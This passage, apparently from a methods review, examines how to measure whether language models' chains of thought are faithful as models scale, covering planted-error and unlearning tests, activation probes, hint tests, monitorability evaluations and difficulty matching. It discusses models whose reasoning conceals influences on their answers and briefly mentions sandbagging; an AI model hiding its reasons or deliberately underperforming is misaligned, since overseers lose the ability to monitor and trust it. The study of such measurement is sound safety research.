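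The same concern applies to text from any outside source. Aravindan and Kejriwal used GSM8K's reference solutions instead of each model's own reasoning, and these solutions may resemble one model's writing more than another's. A scaling study should edit each model's own chain of thought by a fixed rule and keep only the kinds of edit that pass the filter for every model. It should also replace some steps with paraphrases that preserve the meaning and to which the model assigns about the same probability as the errors. If the paraphrases change the answer as often as the errors do, the model is responding to unusual text rather than to the mistakes.

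### Erasing a step from the weights

All these tests change the text and leave the model's knowledge intact. If an experimenter deletes the sentence "Paris is in France", the model still knows where Paris is. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore intervene on the weights:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences.
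2. They train the model to find the content words of one sentence less likely, while penalising changes to its other outputs.
3. They ask the question again without a chain and check whether the answer has changed.
4. They restore the original model and repeat the process for the next sentence.

One method counts a chain of thought as faithful if erasing the knowledge in any one of its sentences from the model changes the answer. Because the model writes no chain in the final test, the method shows whether a sentence expresses knowledge that the model uses when it answers directly, not whether the answer depends on the written text. Even post-hoc reasoning can therefore pass.

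The researchers check that the training made the target sentence less likely and left the model otherwise intact. Answers to 20 unrelated questions from the same dataset stayed the same about 95–99% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU barely moved. They also ran an inserted-mistake test. Their models include two sizes of Llama, and the table shows how often each intervention changed the answer:

| Dataset | Erasing a step, 3B | Erasing a step, 8B | Planted mistake, 3B | Planted mistake, 8B |
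|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 64% | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| OpenBookQA | 69% | 44% | 46% | 18% |
| Sports | 65% | 29% | 65% | 30% |
| StrategyQA | 71% | 31% | 48% | 32% |

The smaller model changed its answer more often in all eight comparisons. This result is suggestive, but the two models come from different releases (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3), and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

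Erasure may also be easier at one model size than another. Tutek and colleagues found that stronger erasure was associated with more changed answers, with an average correlation of 0.94. Erasure was stronger in the 8-billion-parameter model on every dataset except Sports, so weak erasure doesn't explain that model's lower scores on the other three. A scaling study should adjust the training until erasure is equally strong, and equally harmless to other answers, at every size.

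Long chains have an advantage if a chain counts as faithful when any one of its sentences passes. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of changing the answer, a four-sentence chain would pass 34% of the time and a ten-sentence chain 65%. The researchers also score each step by how much the probability of the original answer falls. Averaging this score over the steps avoids the problem.

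The method works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same restriction when it uses the test. The qualifying questions will vary with model size, so researchers should compare models on the questions that qualify for all of them. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful, because the erasure may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

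### Reading the answer from the activations

Probes, which predict a model's eventual answer from its activations partway through the chain, provide a separate kind of evidence because they don't interfere with the model. Averaged over all points in the chain, the best probe for each model in *Reasoning Theater* had these accuracies on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU:

| DeepSeek-R1 model | Probe accuracy |
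|---|---|
| 1.5B, distilled | 55% |
| 7B, distilled | 64% |
| 14B, distilled | 72% |
| 32B, distilled | 73% |
| 671B, original | 88% |

So the final answer is available earlier in larger models, at least on this exam. The last increase is the hardest to interpret because the 671-billion-parameter model is the original R1, while the others are Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs.

Training the probes is another source of error. The researchers tuned the probes' settings only on the largest model, where changing the weight decay alone moved accuracy from 75% to 88%. This 13-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the 32- and 671-billion-parameter models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed at most layers. A fair comparison would tune the probes equally hard for every model and use separate questions to choose the best layer, since larger models usually have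 more layers.

A powerful probe might also solve the question itself instead of reading the model's answer. To check for this, the researchers trained a probe on random labels for the largest model, and its accuracy was only 28%, about the same as guessing. A study should repeat this check at every model size and also compare the probe with always predicting the letter the model chooses most often.

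Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the later steps have no effect on the answer. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was right only for Python 2. The model then reasoned about the difference between the versions and switched to another option. Probes are most useful alongside an intervention. If the answer is readable early and corrupting later steps doesn't change it, the evidence that the reasoning is post hoc is much stronger.

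### Computation alongside the chain

None of the reliance measures can rule out that the model is also working out the answer internally. Suppose a model has computed 1228 internally, reads the altered line "1174 + 64" in its own chain, and answers 1238 because it gives priority to the text. Its answer follows the edit, but without the edit its internal result might have been enough to produce the answer. Xin acknowledges this limit, and Tutek and colleagues similarly object that planted mistakes may lead a model to favour the erroneous text over its actual reasoning.

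Testing the model without a chain of thought gives only partial evidence about whether its answer depends on the written steps. A model that fails without a chain may still do hidden work while writing one, because each extra token gives it more computation. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by replacing chains with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and found no gain in accuracy. This suggests that extra tokens alone weren't helping their 175-billion-parameter model on the eight tasks they tested. However, Xin cites work by Pfau and colleagues showing that models can do some computation over such filler tokens.

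Probes can reveal hidden computation, but a probe's failure is little evidence that there is none. On the same activations from DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe that read one token at a time predicted the final answer 32% of the time, while a probe that combined information across tokens reached 88%. Researchers who tried only the simpler probe could easily have concluded that the activations didn't contain the answer.

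## How can a study measure whether the chain discloses what influenced the answer?

A chain of thought can determine the answer and still leave out the reason the answer changed. To detect such omissions, an experimenter needs to know what influenced the answer, and the easiest way is to add a known influence to the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As *Lie to Me* describes, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer credited to an authority. These features changed models' answers, but the chains didn't mention them.

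The usual version, called the hint test, has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Read the chains from those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

The share that acknowledge it is the disclosure rate. The professor's note about 264 + 964 is a hint of this kind.

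### Switches that the hint didn't cause

Some answers would have changed even without the hint. A model that assigns similar probabilities to two options may pick a different one on a second run, and sometimes the new one will be the hinted option. In those cases the hint had no influence for the chain to disclose, but the test still counts the chain as a failure.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They estimate the number of chance switches from the cases in which the model moves to an option that nobody hinted at. For questions with $n$ options, the share of switches that the hint really caused is

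$$\alpha = 1-\frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model switches to the hinted option, and $q$ is how often it switches to any other new option. Chance switches should spread evenly across the new options, so the expected rate of chance switches to the hinted option is $q/(n-2)$. Dividing the raw disclosure rate by $\alpha$ gives the corrected rate.

Suppose two hypothetical models each have a raw disclosure rate of 49% on four-option questions. Both switch to a different unhinted option 6% of the time, so chance should also move them to the hinted option about 3% of the time. The small model switches to the hinted option 60% of the time, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.95 and a corrected rate of 52%. The large model does so 10% of the time, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.70 and a corrected rate of 70%. The correction therefore raises the rate most for models that rarely switch to the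 hinted option.

The correction also assumes that a model never mentions the professor when it switches answers by chance. If the model mentions the professor whenever the professor is in the prompt, the raw 49% was already right and the correction inflates it. The formula doesn't work with only two options, because it needs a third option to estimate how often the model switches by chance.

*CRoS* (2026) instead uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly before a wrong hint changed its answer. This makes each switch easier to attribute to the hint. But larger models answer more questions correctly, so the questions counted for them also include harder ones.

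### A denominator that changes with size

The disclosure rate covers only the questions on which the model followed the hint, and those can differ between models. Suppose a small model follows hints on 600 of 1,000 questions and a large one on 100, and that those 100 are hard questions on which neither model has much other basis for an answer. On hard questions like these, the models often write in the chain that they are deferring to the professor. On easier questions, they usually give an argument for the answer and don't mention the professor.

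| Invented results | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions on which the hint worked | 100 | 100 |
| Easier questions on which the hint worked | 500 | 0 |
| Disclosure rate on hard questions | 80% | 80% |
| Disclosure rate on easier questions | 30% | no cases |
| Overall disclosure rate | 38% | 80% |
| Questions with undisclosed influence, out of 1,000 | 370 | 20 |

Disclosure seems to double with model size, yet the two models behave identically wherever they can be compared. The same mechanism would produce a false decline in disclosure as size increases if chains disclosed hints more often on easy questions.

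Larger models can follow hints more often than smaller ones. In *Lie to Me*, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model followed them in 34% of runs and the 7-billion-parameter one in 26%.

One remedy is to compare models only on questions where the hint changed every model's answer, although there may be few such questions, and they may be unusual. Another is to write hints of several strengths and choose among them for each model, so that the hints change answers about equally often across models. A study should also report undisclosed influence as a share of all questions, as in the table's last row. That share depends on how often hints change answers as well as how often the chains disclose the influence, but it has the same denominator for every model and is closer to what someone relying on the chains needs to know.

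Fewer cases also make the estimated disclosure rate noisier. If a model follows the hint on 60% of 500 questions, the study has 300 cases, enough to measure a 50% disclosure rate to within about 6 points. The margin grows to 14 points if the model follows the hint on only 10% of the questions, which leaves 50 cases.

### Filtering with repeated samples

Running each question many times gives a better estimate of whether a hint works. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a method that OpenAI released in April 2026. They run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and call the difference in how often the hinted behaviour appears the total effect of the hint:

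$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_{1}-\hat p_{0}$$

If a study keeps every problem where the hint has a positive measured effect, many of those effects may be noise. Even if the hints did nothing, about half would still seem to work. Keeping only problems with large effects removes most of these false positives but creates another bias. Problems pass the cutoff partly by chance, so measuring the effect on the same runs exaggerates it.

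Their solution, cross-fit filtering, uses separate runs for selection and measurement:

1. Randomly put 18 of the 30 runs from each condition in one group and the other 12 in a second group.
2. In the first group, keep the problem only if the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Calculate the score for the problem from the second group, provided that the effect is positive there too.
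4. Average over the problems that remain.

For example, suppose the hinted answer appears in 3 of 18 runs without the hint and 9 of 18 with it. The effect is 33 points and the threshold is 29, so the filter keeps the problem. If the hinted answer appeared in only 7 of 18 runs with the hint, the effect would be 22 points and the threshold 28, so the filter would drop it. The filter therefore removes many problems where the hint has a real but moderate effect, and the results provide little evidence about whether chains disclose weak influences.

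Guan and colleagues had good reason to accept that drawback. In an earlier test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly, their monitorability score (which combines detected influences with false alarms) seemed to fall late in a reinforcement learning run. By then the hints had almost stopped working, and many of the wrong answers weren't the hinted ones. Under the new filter, fewer than 10% of problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is below the share Guan and colleagues require to report a result. A scaling study could show the same misleading drop if hints stop working on the largest models.

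Cross-fitting doesn't give every model the same questions, however. Each model keeps its own set, so the remedies for the denominator are still necessary.

### Twelve open-weight models

The broadest hint test of reasoning models is *Lie to Me*, in which Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested 12 open-weight models from nine families. He used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond. Each question had six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option:

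- a Stanford professor believes the option is correct (sycophancy)
- the model chose it in an earlier conversation (consistency)
- the option always comes first in the list (visual pattern)
- tags in the prompt give it as the answer key (metadata)
- an automated grader expects it (grader)
- someone obtained it by unauthorised access to the answer key (unethical)

Across 41,832 runs, the five hints that add text changed the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. Young left the visual pattern out of the disclosure results because it did so only 186 times. His main judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, classified each chain by whether it depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method, which Young calls the pipeline, searches for telltale phrases and counts any chain that contains one as disclosing the hint. A panel of three other models then votes on the rest.

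| Model | Total parameters (active) | Cases | Disclosure, Sonnet | Disclosure, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B (37B) | 899 | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B (5.1B) | 769 | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 32B | 997 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196B (11B) | 750 | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B) | 1,193 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B (10B) | 554 | 73.1% | 91.2% |
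| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21B (3B) | 900 | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 732 | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7B | 580 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 982 | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 612 | 39.7% | 37.1% |

By the Sonnet judge's count, chains disclosed the hint in 69.7% of all cases. The rate was lowest for consistency (35.5%) and sycophancy (53.9%), followed by metadata (69.9%), grader (77.7%) and unethical hints (79.4%). Chains omitted social pressure most often, whereas Young had expected them to omit subtle hints most. Grader and unethical hints supply 59% of the cases, and giving all five types equal weight lowers the overall rate to 63%. A model's overall rate therefore depends partly on which kinds of hint influence its answers.

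Young found almost no linear relation between disclosure and the logarithm of active parameters (R² = 0.07), and concluded that training and model family matter more than size. The first part of that conclusion, that training and family matter, has clear support because QwQ and the larger OLMo model both have 32 billion parameters but their disclosure rates differ by 25 percentage points.

The evidence against an effect of size is weaker than it looks because it depends on which parameters one counts. For the 11 models of known size, replacing active with total parameters in the same calculation raises R² from 0.07 to about 0.55. With the pipeline's rates, R² for total parameters is 0.49. This doesn't establish an effect of size, because the models with the most total parameters are also among the most accurate, and accuracy without hints by itself accounts for about 47% of the variation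 across all 12 models. A dozen models from so many developers are too few to separate these explanations, so the study is best read as evidence of large differences between models.

### Mention and dependence

The table's last two columns differ even though they describe the same chains, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines why. The overall rate is 74.4% from a search for the phrases alone, 82.6% from the pipeline and 69.7% from the Sonnet judge.

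Most of the disagreement concerns chains that mention the hint and then seem to disregard it. A typical chain includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by a chemistry argument presented as also reaching B. The phrase search counts the mention as disclosure, but the Sonnet judge classifies the argument as independent and the chain as not disclosing a dependence on the professor. For the sycophancy hint, the pipeline's disclosure rate is 97.3% and Sonnet's is 53.9%. In 883 cases only the pipeline found disclosure, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did.

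Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's is closer to the kind of disclosure that matters for faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the professor, so a chain that claims to have reached B independently is probably misleading. The chain's mention of the professor could still alert a monitor, so the looser count is useful too.

Judges can disagree about whether disclosure rises or falls with model size, which is worrying for a scaling study. The two OLMo models are the study's closest match to a single design at two sizes, though they come from slightly different releases. Disclosure rises from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 81% at 32 billion when Sonnet is the judge, but falls from 80% to 72% when the pipeline is. *Lie to Me* describes the ranking of models as stable across judges, but the companion paper reports a rank correlation of only 0.67, with a 95% confidence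 interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

Chain length may add to the problem. The pipeline's panel received only 4,000 characters of each chain, while the median chain from the smaller OLMo model had 3,818 tokens, which is probably well over 10,000 characters. A disclosure outside the excerpt would count as an omission. If chain length changes with model size, the number of disclosures the panel misses also changes.

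Results from different studies are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time, compared with 75% or 95% in Young's data. The judge is only one possible reason for the gap, since Young's hints were more explicit and his version of the model may have been newer.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on which text the judge reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Comparing one model's reasoning with another's final response would produce a large difference unrelated to model size.

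A study should therefore decide in advance what text the judges will read and what instructions they will get. It should use at least two judges, one looking for mentions and one for dependence. Young had no human labels, but people should check a sample of verdicts at every model size, because a judge that is accurate on small models' chains may misread those of large ones.

### Mentions that carry no information

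A model could get a perfect disclosure rate by repeating the whole prompt in every chain. A good measure therefore also has to count mentions of parts of the prompt that didn't influence the answer.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model's explanation contains the word. They test 75 models from 13 families, with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to say whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. When "the building" became "the greyish building", its answer changed from neutral to yes, but the explanation didn't mention the colour.

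From 20,000 insertions on each of three common-sense datasets, they calculate two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often explanations mention words that changed the answer, which is the ordinary disclosure rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often they mention words that didn't. An earlier approach combined these into a correlation between influence and mention, but Siegel and colleagues show that the correlation depends on how often the insertions work:

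$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(TPR-FPR)}{\sqrt{(k\,TPR+FPR)\,\big(k(1-TPR)+(1-FPR)\big)}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of insertions that changed the answer divided by the number that didn't. Suppose two models both mention 60% of influential words and 20% of the others. If insertions change the first model's answers 60% of the time and the second's 10% of the time, their correlations are 0.39 and 0.28. On one dataset, insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer only 1.4% of the time, and at that frequency the same mention rates would give a correlation of 0.12. Larger models that are harder to sway would therefore score lower even if they mentioned words at the same rates.

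Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, avoids this. They ask each model for five kinds of explanation, four ranging from very concise to very comprehensive and one with no length instruction. They then plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for each kind and take the area under the curve that encloses the points. A model whose mentions are unrelated to influence scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. With a single point the score is $(1+TPR-FPR)/2$, so both invented models get 0.7.

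On this measure, larger instruction-tuned models scored higher than smaller ones within each family. All the measures also rose with accuracy on the task. This is the strongest evidence that disclosure improves with size, because it covers many model families and accounts for false mentions. But a random adjective is a mild influence that a model has no incentive to hide, and on common-sense questions a sensible explanation is often also the true one. The researchers caution that the trend may not hold when training gives a model an incentive to conceal its reasons. They also average over explanations written before and after the answer, although only those written before it are chains of thought.

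### Predicting the answer to an altered question

A chain can also convey how a model decides without naming any particular influence. To test this, researchers alter the question and ask a reader, usually another model, to predict the model's new answer. If seeing the chain improves the reader's predictions, the chain contains accurate information about the model's behaviour.

Hase and Potts call the reader a simulator. It sees the original question, the chain, the answer and the altered question. A second simulator sees everything except the chain, which shows how much the chain adds. In their cue experiments the altered question is simply the original without its cue, so predicting the new answer means working out whether the cue mattered. They score the simulator by

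$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{TPR\,(1-FPR)}$$

where the two rates are now the simulator's hits and false alarms. A simulator that always blames the cue scores 0, as does one that never does.

The untrained 4- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models could therefore differ even though both scored 35%. A simulator that catches 12% of influences without any false alarms scores 35%, and so does one that catches 25% but raises false alarms in 51% of the other cases. Hase and Potts found a trade-off of this kind between the 235-billion model and a 30-billion one with 3 billion active parameters. The smaller model's chains acknowledged real influences more often but also claimed influence more often where there was none. The score also depends on the kind of cue. Before training, the 235-billion model scored 53% when told that an option was wrong and 34% when told that an option was right. These results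 show no trend with size, though three sizes and one exam can't rule one out.

Chains helped the simulator much less when the alteration was more general, such as asking the same question about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, gpt-oss-120b's chains initially improved the simulator's accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of real cases that differ in one or two details. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and a predictor then has to say what the model would decide if the patient were older. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

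$$NSG=\frac{Acc_{\text{with}}-Acc_{\text{without}}}{1-Acc_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 25%. Explanations from the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The score rose with every step in size across six Qwen3 models and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. In Qwen3, the share of explanations that misled all five predictors fell from 15.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.4% at 32 billion. Mayne and colleagues interpret these results to mean that weak models explain themselves poorly, and that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable.

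Part of the early rise may occur because stronger models answer more consistently. A weak model may answer similar cases erratically, and no explanation can predict an erratic answer. Researchers could ask each altered question several times and use the rate at which the model's answers agree, instead of 100%, as the maximum possible score.

The alterations must also stay close to the original. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that rates a hummingbird heavier than a pea, citing their weights. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would need to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

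Mayne and colleagues argue that prediction tests will remain useful longer than hint tests, because hints will eventually stop changing capable models' answers, leaving nothing to measure. Their own measure has a milder form of the same problem. If larger models become easy to predict without an explanation, $1-Acc_{\text{without}}$ becomes small and the score becomes noisy.

Another option is to have the model predict what would change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether edits that models proposed to a text changed their own answers, and found that success correlated strongly with model size (0.87). Competence could explain much of this correlation. A model that is good at the task can propose an edit that changes the correct answer, and if it usually answers correctly, its own answer will usually change too.

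### Why reliance and disclosure need separate scores

Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation accurately describes the model's decision. Reliance tests measure the first and disclosure tests measure the second, and the two results could move in opposite directions as models grow. On a fixed set of questions, reliance should eventually fall, while disclosure may improve, as the inserted-word results suggest. On long problems, reliance could rise as models become more competent, while disclosure may fall if training doesn't reward it. Testing these predictions, which come from the mechanisms, requires both measurements on the same models at several sizes.

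*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* shows how much different measurements of the same model can disagree. On the StrategyQA questions, Qwen3-32B's chains almost never disclosed a hint hidden in metadata. But the researchers' estimate of the hint's effect through the chain was negative, meaning that the written reasoning pulled the answer away from the hint. The disclosure test alone would suggest that this reasoning was useless, even though it partly counteracted the hint.

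Averaging reliance and disclosure would hide how each one changes. If reliance falls from 80% to 20% as models grow and disclosure rises from 20% to 80%, the average is 50% for both the smallest and largest models. There is also no natural way to weight the two scores, because reliance is a share of edited chains and disclosure is a share of successful hints. Two disclosure scores may also need to be reported separately. If a model conceals fewer influences but reports more that had no effect, it is more useful to someone who wants to miss nothing but less useful to someone who must investigate every reported influence.

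## How should task difficulty be matched across model sizes?

Suppose a small and a large model answer the same questions. Both have a reliance of 0.6 on questions they can't answer without a chain of thought and 0.1 on questions they can. The small model can answer 40% of the questions without a chain, and the large one can answer 90%. The small model's average reliance is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, and the large one's is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The large model's average is 0.25 lower, even though the two models have the same reliance on each type of question.

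If the large model can answer everything the small one can, there are three groups of questions:

| Who can answer without a chain | Share of questions | Reliance, small model | Reliance, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the large model | 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Neither model | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All questions | 100% | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The whole decline comes from the questions that only the large model can answer without a chain.

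The total effect of size is the change in faithfulness on the same tasks, which here is −0.25. The direct effect is the change that remains when capability on the task stays fixed, which here is 0. As Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, an experimenter measures a total effect by changing the cause and letting everything else respond, and a direct effect by changing the cause while holding constant whatever lies between it and the outcome. In this example, no-CoT accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing reasoning, lies between size and reliance.

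Performance is more accurately called an intermediate cause than a confounder, the term used by commenters on the 2023 scaling study, because increasing a model's size is part of what makes it perform better. Adjusting for an intermediate cause removes some of the effect. For example, in simulated data from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), the total effect is 0.48, but an analysis that controls for an intermediate variable finds only 0.35 because the other 0.13 passes through that variable.

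Someone who plans to replace a small model with a large one needs the total effect. The direct effect measures whether larger models use their chains differently on tasks where they need them equally. It is also more likely to hold for other sets of tasks. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which can cause it too. The pill's total effect depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, whereas its direct effect is the same in any population. Similarly, the total effect of model size depends on how many questions only the large model can answer without a chain. If neither model could answer any of the questions without one, the total effect would be 0.

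A study should report both the total effect and the direct effect because either one alone can mislead. A reader who sees only the total effect might conclude that large models make little use of their chains even on hard problems. A reader might not realise from the direct effect alone that the large model no longer needs a chain for most questions on this list.

*Reasoning Theater* reports a total effect of this kind. On the same exam questions, smaller models had a smaller gap between the answer a probe could read from their activations and the answer a reader could find in their text. The paper attributes this to the questions being harder for the smaller models. Difficulty also mattered within a single model. The paper measures the difference in how the probe's and the reader's accuracy grow over the chain, where 0 means they grow together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on MMLU-Redux and 0.01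 on the harder GPQA-Diamond.

The direct effect may depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the large model's reliance were 0.7 on questions it can't answer without a chain and 0.05 on those it can. With the small model's mix, the large model's average reliance would be 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the small model. With the large model's mix, its average would be 0.115, compared with 0.15 for the small model. The direct effect would be positive for the first mix and negative for the second. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a drug works only in patients who take aspirin, so its direct effect depends on the aspirin dose the experimenter chooses. A study should therefore report reliance for each group of questions before averaging.

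Experimenters can't set a model's ability to answer a question as they can set a patient's aspirin dose. They can therefore compare two models on identical questions at equal ability only where both or neither can answer without a chain. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers such comparisons under the name principal stratification. In the example, there are 100 questions that neither model can answer without a chain, so each model's rate on them is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. A study needs many questions that even its largest model can't answer without a chain.

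### Why a study shouldn't keep only correct answers

Researchers often plant errors only in chains that led to a correct answer, because the error's effect is then easier to see. This leaves a different set of questions for each model, so it doesn't really equalise performance, even though every model is right on all the questions that remain.

Two more hypothetical models take a harder test of 1,000 questions. As before, reliance is 0.1 on questions a model can answer without a chain of thought and 0.6 on all others.

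| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer without a chain | 100 | 300 |
| Can answer only with a chain | 20 | 500 |
| Can't answer either way | 880 | 200 |
| Average reliance, all questions | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Average reliance, correctly answered questions | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The filter changes the trend with model size from a fall to a rise because it removes nearly all the questions on which the small model needed its chain of thought, but keeps most of those on which the large model did.

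Keeping only the questions that both models get right leaves at most 120, and the large model can probably answer all of them without a chain of thought. Reliance would then fall from 0.18 to 0.10. This comparison uses the same questions for both models, but it excludes every question hard enough to show whether the large model relies on its chain of thought when it has to.

Jia and Mu (2026) ran a planted-mistake test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. For Gemma 2 9B, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, which left 7,691 of 11,390. They acknowledge that this filter discarded a larger share of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, than of GSM8K's school arithmetic. The filter probably also favoured questions near the limit of the model's ability. This skewed selection would be a bigger problem in a comparison of model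 sizes, because the filter would discard a different share of questions at each size.

Experimenters can fix this by keeping every question and counting only answers that follow from the edited chain of thought. This requires tasks where they can work out what those answers are.

### Tasks with an adjustable number of steps

Experimenters can match difficulty by varying the length of the task. They measure each model's no-CoT accuracy at every length, then compare models at the lengths where their accuracies match. For example, a small model might add four numbers while a large one adds sixteen.

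Lanham and colleagues could have used their addition problems to match difficulty across model sizes, but they compared the models on the same sums. The rise they found in the same-answer rate is therefore a total effect, which includes any effect of the sums being easier for larger models. If the sums were equally hard for each model, reliance on the chain of thought could stay the same as model size increases, or even grow.

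To match a larger model's accuracy to a smaller one's, the problem lengths have to be close together. In the letter puzzle Xin used, the two lengths were too far apart. Without a chain of thought, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 58% of two-swap problems but did no better than chance on four-swap ones, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 23% of two-swap problems. The study has no three-swap problems, so the larger model's accuracy isn't close to 23% at any length.

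Changing a problem's length can also change how many steps follow a planted error. In Jia and Mu's experiments, Gemma followed the error to a wrong answer 20% of the time when one or two steps remained and 41% when nine or more did. If larger models get longer problems, they may follow more errors simply because more steps come after the error. An experimenter can avoid this by adding the extra steps before the error, so that the number after it stays fixed.

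Measured accuracy is a better basis for matching difficulty than human judgement. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reason for longer, the problems they fail differ more from the problems people consider difficult. Chain length followed the human ratings more closely than it followed the model's own chance of success. School grade and chain length are therefore unreliable ways to match difficulty for models.

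The main limit of adjustable tasks is that they are artificial. Nobody can make a question about contract law harder by adding identical steps, and a model may use its chain of thought differently on that kind of question.

### Groups of equal no-CoT accuracy

For ordinary questions, researchers can measure how often each model answers each question correctly without a chain, then sort the questions into groups such as 0–20% and 20–40%. They compare models within each group and combine the results using the same weights for every model:

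$$D=\sum_b w_b\,\big(R_{\text{large},b}-R_{\text{small},b}\big)$$

Here $R$ is a model's reliance in group $b$, $w_b$ is the weight of that group, and $D$ is an estimate of the direct effect. In the opening example, the difference is 0 in both groups, so $D$ is 0 for any choice of weights.

Guessing can spoil this. Suppose those questions have four options and the researchers test each one only once. Among the questions it can't answer without a chain, the small model guesses correctly on 150 of 600 and the large model on 25 of 100. These lucky guesses are counted as questions the model can answer without a chain, and they make up 27% of that group for the small model and 3% for the large one. Reliance within the group then appears to fall from 0.24 to 0.11, although the direct effect is 0. Testing each question many times with the options in different orders would remove most of this error.

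A model can fail without a chain because it needs to work through several steps or because it doesn't know a fact, in which case writing more won't help. Jia and Mu found that Gemma followed planted errors 8% of the time on high-school psychology and 54% of the time on global facts, both subjects in the MMLU exam. The rate on global facts is probably high because a model that doesn't know a fact has little reason to reject a confident false statement about it. This reliance differs from needing the chain to carry out a calculation. Grouping questions by accuracy both with and without a chain separates the two cases. The most informative questions are those that a model usually gets wrong without a chain and right with one.

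Jia and Mu measured difficulty only by accuracy with a chain, and they acknowledge that it mixes the difficulty of the task with the competence of the model. Three of their results show how much can still vary when this accuracy is similar:

| Model | Task | Accuracy with a chain | Followed the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 58% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 55% | 12% |
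| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU | 52% | 3% |

These rows differ in model, task and type of error, so they don't show which difference matters most. But they do show that a study can't ignore what the questions are when it matches models on accuracy, so it should match them within one task.

Within a single model, difficulty still seems to matter a lot. Gemma followed planted errors 4% of the time on GSM8K, 22% on MMLU and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, where its accuracy was 87%, 75% and 58% respectively. Part of that rise comes from the scoring. Two people who checked a random sample put the rates at 0%, 15% and 24%, which keeps the tasks in the same order but reduces the increase from 37 percentage points to 24.

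### Estimating difficulty and ability together

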